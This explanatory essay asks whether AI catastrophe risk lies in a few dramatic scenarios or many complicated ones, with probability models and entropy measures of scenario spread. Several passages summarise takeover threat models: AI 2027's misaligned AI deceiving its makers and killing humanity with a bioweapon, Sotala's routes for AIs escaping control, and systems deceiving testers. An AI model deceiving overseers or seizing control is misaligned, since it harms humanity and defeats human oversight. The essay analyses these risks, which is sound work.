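# Whether catastrophic AI outcomes come down to a few dramatic scenarios or many unlikely, complicated ones

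## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Researchers who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity's future disagree about how that would happen. Some think nearly all the danger comes from one kind of event, in which an AI system far more capable than people takes control of the world and everyone dies. Others expect harm from many sources, much of it slow and messy, and think no single scenario is likely. Two published stories show how different these views are.

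AI 2027, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes an invented American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems that take over the work of AI research. The systems become superhuman and misaligned, meaning that they acquire goals their makers did not intend. OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them, but a Chinese rival is only a few months behind, and in the scenario's "race" ending the company carries on. The US government puts the AI to work throughout the military and in policymaking, and uses it to build up a robot industry. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills all humans with a biological weapon. In mid-2030 it silently infects almost everyone, then triggers the infection with a chemical spray, and "most are dead within hours" (passage reproduced in the Des Moines magazine Cityview, 2025).

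The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) tells a very different story in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, set in 2040 after more than a decade of badly managed automation. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, the United States and China lead rival economic blocs, and fabricated video has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and hospitals and communications fail. Governments have too much trouble at home to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover. No superhuman system plans any of this, and each problem looks survivable by itself.

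### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts such events by what they leave behind: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world in which civilization survives but stays stuck in a terrible form. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow might be one even if it killed nobody.

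Extinction, the death of every human being, is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe, though writers do not always distinguish the two. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he will use "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of existential risk, to mean only the chance that AI kills us all. By that definition, Kasirzadeh's story is an x-risk only if the collapse kills everyone, whereas by Ord's it is enough that civilization never recovers.

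An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals people do not share make the most consequential decisions about the future. The race ending of AI 2027 is a takeover followed by extinction, but a takeover does not have to lead to extinction. A system that ran the world for its own purposes and left people a few cities to live in would still have taken over.

Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not people die. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) say humans are disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They describe how this could happen without any AI system plotting to take power, as firms and governments replace people with cheaper and better machines until human wishes no longer affect how those institutions run. In the milder form, which they call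 relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while the economy serves ends they did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities because AI systems outbid them.

Humanity could lose control through an AI takeover, and perhaps also through rule by a few people with obedient AI. In the second ending of AI 2027, a committee of company leaders and officials controls a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) and happens to use its power in a way that is largely good for the world. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on whether humanity still controls its future when a committee makes the decisions.

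A scenario is a description of how a catastrophe comes about, at a stated level of detail. "A misaligned AI kills everyone" is a scenario. So is the version with the chemical spray in mid-2030, which is one of many ways the broader description could come true.

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where P(A | B) is the probability of A supposing B. The computer scientist Boaz Barak supplies a real example in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He supposes that the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that roughly matches people across intellectual work, has gone very badly, and asks what the cause would be. His guess is a "hot mess", a combination of many factors with no single event to blame. Barak also thinks it more likely than not that things will go well,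 and the two opinions fit together easily. If the chance of a bad outcome were 20%, and the chance of a hot mess given a bad outcome were 60%, then the chance of a hot mess would be 12%. (The percentages are only for illustration; he gives none.)

The last term is p(doom), an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. It spread well beyond the AI industry in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. A few weeks later, the economist and columnist Tim Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). He is sceptical of the whole exercise of estimating it.

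People who state a p(doom) often mean different things by doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10–25%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists the same figure for Amodei but defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, so someone who read only Shendruk would think Amodei had made a much more specific forecast.

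Some definitions of p(doom) also restrict the cause. The critical review *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, which covers only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. Its author puts the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so a definition that included those ways would raise the figure to near 10%. Estimates also differ in their deadlines, and some are conditional on somebody building a superhuman system.

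### Routes, endings and speed

An argument about whether AI catastrophe means a few scenarios or many can be about the number of routes to catastrophe, the number of possible outcomes, or how sudden the event would be. These can vary independently, and people who confuse them can think they disagree when they don't, or overlook a real disagreement.

A route is the chain of events that leads to a catastrophe. Barak lists several kinds. People could use AI for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Misaligned systems could escape control. A small group could use AI to seize a democracy, or authoritarian states could gain the upper hand over democratic ones. He also includes the hot mess, and notes that these kinds can overlap.

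Having many routes to catastrophe is different from having one route with many causes, though people describe both as "many scenarios". The disaster in Kasirzadeh's story requires a cyberattack, a fragile economy and a distrustful public at the same time. That is one complicated route, whereas a bioweapon, a coup and an escaped AI would be three simpler routes if each could cause a catastrophe alone.

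An ending is the state of the world that a catastrophe leaves. There are far fewer endings than routes, and Ord lists three. Sorting by ending groups very different stories together. A terrorist group might design a pandemic with an AI's help, or an AI might release one for its own reasons. These routes have little in common, but if either pandemic kills everybody, the ending is the same.

It can be hard to say whether a catastrophe is fast or slow. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which abrupt large-scale events bring extinction or permanent decline, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She quotes Ord as holding the decisive view because he describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But Ord also allows for deaths that come slowly. The essay *Clarifying existential risks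 and existential catastrophes* quotes his remark that people today might make a much later climate disaster almost certain. He suggests that the existential catastrophe would then be happening now, when humanity's potential is lost, and the deaths would come afterwards.

A scenario can be sudden in its build-up, its point of no return or the harm itself. In AI 2027 the build-up takes about three years and the killing takes hours. The point of no return probably falls between the two, when the government depends on the AI so heavily that it is very unlikely to shut it down. The build-up in Kasirzadeh's scenario is much longer, but its blackout is as abrupt as anything in AI 2027.

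A slow catastrophe could still kill everyone. Kulveit and colleagues describe humans gradually losing influence without any sudden jump in AI capabilities. They think this could plausibly end in extinction, the same outcome as the bioweapon, because human life takes a great deal of land and energy that other users would by then control.

A person can consistently believe that catastrophe has many possible routes but only one ending. Suppose someone sees ten ways for a misaligned superhuman system to escape human control. For example, a company might rush its testing, a foreign state might steal a model and run it carelessly, or a system might deceive its examiners. She gives each way a probability of 1%, assumes that no two happen together, and thinks that every one of them ends with everybody dead. That ending is then 10% likely, though no single route to it is more than 1% likely. She would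 say that the danger is spread across many routes but concentrated in one ending. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known pessimists about AI, hold roughly this view, with much higher probabilities.

The reverse combination is also consistent. Someone might think an AI takeover is the only serious route to catastrophe but have no idea whether the systems in charge would kill people, keep them or ignore them.

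### The concentrated view and the dispersed view

On the concentrated view, one or a few scenarios account for most of the probability of catastrophe. Its proponents usually argue that superhuman AI, if anyone builds it soon, will most likely take control and wipe out humanity, and that the alternatives are too improbable to deserve much attention. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "niche scenarios" should not distract from that outcome.

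The dispersed view spreads the probability of catastrophe across many scenarios, each unlikely alone, some of which are gradual or leave survivors. Barak's guess about a hot mess fits this view, as does the idea of a polycrisis, in which separate crises worsen one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a survey result that also fits: AI safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2020 gave the main scenarios about equal probabilities.

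Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, argue that a gradual route to catastrophe is real and that researchers have neglected it. Someone could accept their arguments without holding the dispersed view, because they could still think a sudden takeover is far more probable.

### The total and how it divides

How likely a catastrophe is and what it would consist of are separate questions, because the overall probability of a catastrophe doesn't determine how likely each scenario is, given that a catastrophe happens. These conditional probabilities add up to 100% if the scenarios cover every case without overlapping. Multiplying a scenario's conditional probability by the overall probability of a catastrophe gives the probability of that scenario.

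Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. The figures below are invented, and each possible catastrophe is counted in only one row.

| What happens | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI takes control and kills everyone | 9% | 1% |
| AI systems take control and people live on without a say | 0.4% | 2% |
| People use AI to make a weapon that ends civilization | 0.3% | 2% |
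| A small group uses AI to rule permanently | 0.2% | 2% |
| Several crises combine, with no main cause | 0.1% | 3% |
| Total | 10% | 10% |

Ana and Ben would give the same answer to a survey that asked only for p(doom), but they would react differently to news. If researchers found a reliable way to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, and this ruled out the first two rows without changing the others, Ana's total would fall from 10% to 0.6%, while Ben's would fall only to 7%.

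Real estimates that look similar can differ in the same way. The reviewer whose p(doom) is 2.6% has a total close to 10% once other ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment are included, and misaligned AI makes up only about a quarter of that. Hubinger's figure is above 10%, but it covers only the death of all humans within ten years. His total for all existential catastrophes, including ones that people survive, could be considerably higher.

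Harford retells a story from a 1996 book by Kees van der Heijden, a writer on business strategy, about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, without thinking seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Harford points out that even if their forecast was perfectly accurate, they would have learned nothing from it about laptops and game consoles.

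## How the division into scenarios affects the answer

Ana and Ben each divide a 10% chance of catastrophe into five scenarios, but they could as easily have used two or five hundred. Ana puts 9% on a superhuman AI that takes control and kills everyone. If she split that scenario by weapon, year and company responsible, she would have many scenarios with well under 1% each. Her view would then look more dispersed than Ben's, even though her beliefs had not changed.

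### Why any detailed story is unlikely

Adding a detail to a scenario can lower its probability but never raise it, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B | A) is at most 1. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone is 10%. If it would use a biological weapon in 40% of those cases, the scenario with the weapon has a probability of 4%. If 5% of those attacks would involve a chemical trigger, the probability falls to 0.2%, and if 10% of the attacks with a trigger would come in 2030, it falls to 0.02%. People often judge the more detailed scenario more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

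Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the detailed scenario AI 2027, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones give people something to argue with. For example, his team had to choose a particular goal for its fictional AI, and he recalls giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Each extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of scenarios and makes each one less likely. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how officials built an earlier set of scenarios from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The officials removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new edition scores six uncertainties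 from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and again describes five. The office gives no likelihoods and expects the real future to mix elements of all five, so it would be a mistake to give each one a one-in-five chance.

### Ten turning points

A forecaster might describe the next few years as ten turning points, such as whether a company keeps its lead, whether a government steps in, and whether a safety test catches a fault. Each turning point has two possible outcomes, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. The expected outcome at each one has a probability of 0.9, whatever happens at the others.

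| Departures from the expected path | Number of paths | Probability of each | Probability together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 35% | 35% |
| One | 10 | 3.9% | 39% |
| Two | 45 | 0.43% | 19% |
| Three | 120 | 0.048% | 5.7% |
| Four or more | 848 | 0.005% or less | 1.3% |

If each of ten steps has a 0.9 chance of going as expected, whatever happens at the others, the path where all ten do has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A path with exactly one departure has a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. The expected path is therefore at least nine times as likely as any other single path, but there is still a 65% chance that events follow one of the others.

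With thirty turning points, there are more than a billion paths, and the probability of the expected one falls to about 4%. The most probable number of departures is now three. There are 4,060 ways to depart exactly three times, each with a probability of about 1 in 17,200, for a combined probability of 24%. The expected path is still 729 times more likely than any one of them.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, says that AI 2027 has this problem. It says the AI 2027 team wrote the scenario by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step, which made it "unrealistically smooth". In reality there are wars, scandals and sudden tariffs. Adding a few such events would make the story more like real history but less likely to come true, because those particular events probably won't happen.

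Lifland gave a numerical example on AXRP. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely option will never include it. But over five years, roughly the span of AI 2027, the chance that no such event happens is only 16%. Lifland thinks his team should probably have included more such events.

The same gap affects dates. When the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, the team thought 2027 was the single likeliest year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old likeliest year with newer figures based on medians, which made the team seem to have changed their minds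 more than they had.

Supporters of the concentrated view can accept all of this. A path that departs from the expected one in three places may still end in the same takeover, so the arithmetic implies that detailed forecasts will usually be wrong, but we can't use it to work out how many different endings to expect.

### Measuring the spread

The simplest measure of spread is the share of the probability that the top few scenarios hold. The five most likely paths hold 50% with ten turning points and 6% with thirty. Ana's most likely scenario has 90% of her total, and Ben's has 30% of his. This measure is easy to understand, but somebody has to decide how many scenarios count as a few, and it ignores how the rest of the probability is distributed.

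The effective number of scenarios takes every scenario into account. It is exp(H), where H = −Σ p ln p and the probabilities p add up to 1. H is the entropy, which measures how surprising the outcome will be on average, and taking the exponential turns it into a count. The effective number is n if n scenarios are equally likely, but barely more than 1 if one scenario is nearly certain, however many others are on the list. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, explains the measure mainly as a way to count species, but also applies it to the alphabet. English has 26 letters, but their frequencies are so uneven that the effective number is about 17.

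Each turning point contributes −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.325, to H. Ten turning points contribute 3.25, and exp(3.25) is about 26, so the probability is as spread out as it would be over 26 equally likely paths, although 1,024 are possible. With thirty turning points, the effective number is about 17,200. Ana's and Ben's probabilities each total 10%, so dividing each probability by 10% gives shares that add up to 1. The effective number is then 1.6 for Ana's five scenarios and 4.7 for Ben's.

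In information theory, the typical set is a group of unremarkable outcomes that together hold almost all the probability. MacKay (2003), in *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of his textbook, illustrates it with strings of 100 digits, where each digit is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The most likely string is all zeros, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000. He prints fifteen randomly drawn strings, and each contains between seven and sixteen 1s. The typical set consists of strings like these, whose probabilities are close, on a logarithmic scale, to the value that the entropy predicts, and it excludes the string of all zeros because that string's probability is too high.

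In the thirty-step example, the paths with three departures are at the centre of the typical set, and each has a probability of 1 divided by the effective number. The typical set fits the ten-step example only loosely, because one path still has a third of the probability. MacKay also warns against thinking that typical outcomes are equally likely. Among his fifteen strings, the most probable is nearly 400 million times as likely as the least probable.

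All these figures assume that the turning points are independent. Suppose instead that all ten depend on a single fact, so that either all go as expected or none do. Each turning point still has a 0.9 probability of going as expected, but now the whole expected path has a probability of 0.9 too, and the effective number drops from 26 to 1.4.

### What counting scenarios cannot tell us

The effective number depends on the choice of categories. Leinster gives the example of a community with two equally common genera, one made up of 45 equally common species and the other of five. Its effective number of genera is 2, but its effective number of species is 30. Similarly, if Ana splits her 9% scenario into nine versions of 1% each, her effective number rises from 1.6 to 11.4, more than twice Ben's.

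A measure could account for some scenarios being nearly the same. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists rules that ecologists have proposed for measuring diversity, including that merging two identical species should change nothing, but notes that most of the usual indices treat all species as completely different. To account for similarity between AI scenarios, somebody would have to decide how similar a pandemic released by an AI is to one released by terrorists with an AI's help. People who disagree about the number of scenarios would probably disagree about that too.

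Ana's nine versions still add up to 9%. Splitting a scenario adds no probability, so having many ways a catastrophe could happen is not by itself a reason to think it more likely. But if Ana reached her total by adding up the routes she knew about, she should raise it when she learns of one she had missed.

A related mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely and then count. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the pattern as arguing that, because there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In the case of AI, the argument is that few of the goals a superintelligence could have are compatible with human survival, so it will probably have one that isn't. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to assuming that outcomes are equally likely just because nobody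 knows of a reason to favour one. They say this assumption works for dice because people make dice to behave that way, and that even then it fails if we divide the outcomes more finely. For instance, a die has 6 faces, 12 edges and 8 corners. If it were equally likely to come to rest on any of these 26 parts, it would land on a face only 23% of the time.

The objection doesn't show that AI systems will have safe goals. Someone might have good evidence that training tends to produce dangerous ones, but the case for danger would have to rest on that evidence because the count can't support it.

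The way a question divides the possibilities also affects the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's answers lean towards equal shares for whatever events the question lists. They suspect that people start with equal probabilities and adjust too little. If so, a survey with one takeover scenario and four others will tend to produce a lower probability of takeover than one with four takeover scenarios and one other. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of earlier experiments, found support for the effect, but it depended more on context than expected. The effect may partly explain why AI researchers surveyed in 2020 gave the main scenarios about equal probabilities, though they may simply have thought them about equally likely.

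### Removing one cause

A more useful measure is the share of the total risk that would disappear if one named cause were removed. If the chance of catastrophe is T now and would be R without the cause, that share is (T − R) / T. Splitting scenarios more finely changes neither T nor R, so Ana would get the same answer with five rows or five hundred.

The test can show that a prominent detail hardly matters. Lifland told AXRP that the biological weapon in AI 2027 was just one specific mechanism, and that the outcome is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything. If he is right, making biological weapons impossible would barely reduce the danger in that situation, because the AIs would use something else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one pathway,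 but that a claim about the overall risk must also consider alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

The shares for different causes don't have to add up to 100%. Kasirzadeh's imagined collapse needs both a cyberattack and a fragile society, so removing either would prevent it, and the whole collapse counts toward both shares. Each cause should be narrow enough for somebody to act on. Removing "AI" would prevent every AI catastrophe, but knowing that doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The share should also reflect what would happen if someone removed the cause, rather than what happens in worlds that lack it anyway. A world in which companies never rush their products may also have stricter regulators, who would account for some of its safety.

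Ben's list shows how scenarios listed separately can share a cause. Suppose he decides that most of his rows depend on companies releasing powerful models before anyone has tested them properly. Untested models might pursue goals of their own, help people build weapons, or fail at the same time after businesses and governments have come to rely on them. A small group could still seize power with a well-tested, obedient AI, so better testing would lower the probability in that row less than in the others. The figures are again invented.

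| What happens | Ben's estimate now | If companies tested properly |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI takes control and kills everyone | 1% | 0.1% |
| AI systems take control and people live on without a say | 2% | 0.2% |
| People use AI to make a weapon that ends civilization | 2% | 0.4% |
| A small group uses AI to rule permanently | 2% | 1% |
| Several crises combine, with no main cause | 3% | 0.3% |
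| Total | 10% | 2% |

Ben's effective number of scenarios is still 4.7 out of a possible five, and no row accounts for more than 30% of his total. But proper testing would remove 80% of the risk he estimates, while a reliable way to prevent misaligned goals would remove only 30%.

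## Multiplying steps and adding routes

Ben adds up the probabilities of his five rows because each row is a separate way for things to go wrong. To estimate a single row, he might break it into steps that must all happen, such as a company building a dangerous system and then failing to contain it, and multiply their probabilities. Adding tends to produce higher results than multiplying, and some researchers think this explains part of the gap between the best-known estimates of AI risk.

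### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

In a conjunctive model, catastrophe needs several conditions to hold together. For conditions C1 to Cn, the probability is

P(C1 and … and Cn) = P(C1) × P(C2 | C1) × … × P(Cn | C1 and … and Cn−1).

The probability that all the conditions hold can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. If the conditions are independent, each conditional probability equals the unconditional one, so we can multiply the unconditional probabilities.

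In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. If route i has probability p_i, then

max p_i ≤ P(any) ≤ Σ p_i.

The total probability of catastrophe is the sum of the routes' probabilities if no two routes can happen together, and equals the highest single probability if the other routes happen only alongside the most likely one. If the routes are independent, it is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). Ten routes with a probability of 5% each could therefore give any total from 5% to 50%, and would give about 40% if they were independent.

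Most real disasters mix the two forms. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example D = (C1 and C2) or C3, for which

P(D) = P(C1 and C2) + P(C3) − P(C1 and C2 and C3).

If a cyberattack has a 30% chance of cutting off power on several continents, and governments would then have a 20% chance of failing to restore order, this route to catastrophe has a probability of 30% × 20%, or 6%. If there is also an independent 4% chance that somebody designs a pandemic with an AI's help, the probability of at least one of the two catastrophes is 6% + 4% − 0.24%, or about 9.8%. The 0.24% is the probability that both happen, which is subtracted because the sum counts it twice.

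In a conjunctive model of catastrophe, several things must all go wrong. If humanity loses control only after six failures, preventing any one of them is enough to keep control. A disjunctive model has many separate routes to catastrophe, and humanity must avoid all of them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known conjunctive model comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each of six premises a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

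| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
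| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility was Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress. Anyone who now takes feasibility for granted can replace it with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. He thought incentives would probably be strong because planning and an understanding of the world help with many tasks, but he acknowledged that collections of specialized systems might do the same work.

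Carlsmith found the relative difficulty of building safe systems harder to judge. Developers pick systems that behave well in training, without directly controlling or understanding their goals, so a bad goal could go unnoticed. But a dangerous system also has to look worth using, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system deceived its testers. He wasn't sure how common this would be, especially with developers watching for it.

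If tempting but dangerous systems were much easier to build than safe ones, he thought somebody would probably use them and cause great damage. Companies have good reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, and smaller accidents might warn them, but some developers would be careless and others would feel pressure to keep up. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he gave damage of that size a 40% chance of growing into a permanent loss of human power. He was nearly certain that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, though he said he had not thought about this premise very much.

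In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without saying which premises' probabilities had changed. Small changes would have been enough, since probabilities of 75%, 85%, 50%, 70%, 50% and 95% for the six premises multiply to 10.6%. His own pessimistic and optimistic values gave totals ranging from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

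Carlsmith also treated the product as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if a premise were false. For instance, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The total leaves out people misusing obedient AI, so it covers only the first two rows of Ana's and Ben's tables, where AI systems take control.

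### Sotala's alternatives

Critics sometimes object that AI takeover stories need a long series of events to happen in order. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, the researcher Kaj Sotala replied that each event could happen in several ways. An AI could gain a decisive advantage over people because new software suddenly made use of idle computing power, because AIs designed ever faster hardware, or because an AI kept making itself smarter. People could also hand over one task after another until AI systems ran most of society. Preventing one of these would not be enough, and they could reinforce one another.

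Sotala extends the argument to other steps toward catastrophe in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. An AI would not have to be better than people at everything if it were good enough at manipulation, cyberattacks or biological weapons. It might not have to escape, either. Its owners could release it to make money or commit terrorism, or because they thought it deserved freedom or wrongly believed it was safe. An AI that officially only gave advice could be in charge in practice if its advice had always been right and no employee dared to ignore it.

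Sotala also questions how much power an AI would need to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough of a lead to achieve "complete world domination". Sotala adds a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. An AI with only a small chance of winning might still attack if it expected a rival AI to become stronger in the meantime. In one of his scenarios, many weak AIs attack for this reason and do terrible damage before people contain them.

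Ten million deaths would not by themselves be an existential catastrophe. Sotala argues that the damage could weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to cooperate, so that the next AI to escape control did even more harm. A major advantage could therefore lead to existential catastrophe, but only if further harm followed.

Sotala's scenarios mix the two forms, since each takes one option from several lists, such as how the AI becomes capable and how it gets free. More options make a step more likely, but the other steps still have to happen. If an AI had three independent ways of getting free, each with a 30% chance, it would get free 66% of the time. If a free AI then had a 20% chance of turning on people and winning, the chance of a takeover would be 13%. He gives no probabilities, so his argument shows that multiplying the probabilities of one story's details underestimates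 the risk, but not by how much.

### Survival as the unlikely outcome

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares gave a much higher estimate than Carlsmith. He thought misaligned AI was more than 90% likely to bring ruin within the lifetimes of people then alive. He wrote, "Saving the world requires threading the needle; destroying the world is the default," in response to readers who kept telling him that humanity would have to hit a very narrow target to end in catastrophe.

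He lists more than a dozen things that must go right. Some concern the state of the world. A way to use early AGI to prevent disaster must exist, a leading developer must adopt it and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not interfere. Others are technical, such as spotting every lethal problem early enough to solve it, often without an AGI to study. The developer's staff must also be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under enormous pressure, and must not leak the technology or split into rival groups.

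Soares calls this a toy model and says that some items could make up for others. For example, cooperation between countries might matter less with a good enough technical solution. The commenter titotal noticed a more serious gap. The list depends on the unstated assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith had included a similar step explicitly and given it a probability of 40%. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. His example was a computer program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He accepted that this did not prove that AI would be as far ahead of people in practical science.

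### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate probabilities by multiplying many steps usually get answers that are too low. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

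According to Yudkowsky, people make three mistakes when they multiply the probabilities of stages. They fail to imagine how much their opinions would change if the early stages had happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so adding more stages can make almost anything look impossible. For example, if twenty stages each have a true conditional probability of 95%, the total is 36%, but someone who cautiously gives each one 80% will get 1.2%.

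Trump's nomination is weak evidence that the method is generally bad, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimates about reviving frozen bodies. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had found only one route likely enough to matter. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performed before anybody called it a fallacy. Carlsmith also knew about the problem, but pointed out that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this was much of a test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

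Adding can cause the opposite error. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates build up across many routes. If twenty routes that can't happen together each have a true probability of 0.5%, the total is 10%, but someone who gives each one 2% will get 40%. The post also says that people rarely do this sum, and more often just call the case for something "disjunctive" and let the listener assume that the total is high.

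### Steps that share a cause

Soares expected critics to accuse him of a version of the same mistake, since multiplying the chances of clearing many hurdles makes survival look too unlikely if the hurdles are related. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of clearing each hurdle considered alone. The hurdles may be independent, or they may all depend on how competent people turn out to be. In the second case, suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent enough to clear every hurdle, and that otherwise it has a separate 37.5% chance at each one. The chance of clearing any single hurdle is still 50%.

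| Hurdles | Chance of clearing all if independent | Chance of clearing all if they depend on competence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

With related hurdles, each success is evidence that humanity is competent, so the chance of clearing the next one rises from 50% to 63%, 78%, 89% and finally 95%. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the correct chance of clearing all five, 21%. Using 50% for every hurdle would give 3.1%, because it ignores the evidence from earlier successes.

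The table also applies to five steps towards catastrophe. In that case, ignoring a shared cause would make catastrophe look too unlikely. The same mistake would therefore make Carlsmith's estimate too low and Soares's too high.

The chance of survival in the example never falls below 20%, however many hurdles we add. Soares made the same point in reply to the objection, agreeing that the hurdles were correlated and saying that listing more of them could not push his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. But he thought that chance was small, citing the US government's response to COVID-19, including its ban on private testing early in the pandemic. He also allowed that people might avoid the problem altogether, for instance by learning to copy human brains into computers before anyone built AGI.

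The chance of survival can fall below this floor if even a competent humanity sometimes fails. If it had a 95% chance of clearing each hurdle, instead of certainty, its chance of clearing ten would fall to 60%, and the overall chance of survival would be about 12%. In both cases, once the list is long, the chance of survival depends much more on the probability that humanity is competent than on the number of hurdles. Soares himself names humanity's competence as the one thing that could overturn his argument.

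### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Carlsmith gave a single number for each premise, although he was very unsure about some of them. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates tried to account for that uncertainty. He surveyed 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His six questions followed Carlsmith's premises with two main changes: respondents assumed that somebody would invent AGI, and a new question separated AI that gets out of control from AI that people deliberately order to do something catastrophic. The average answers were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%.

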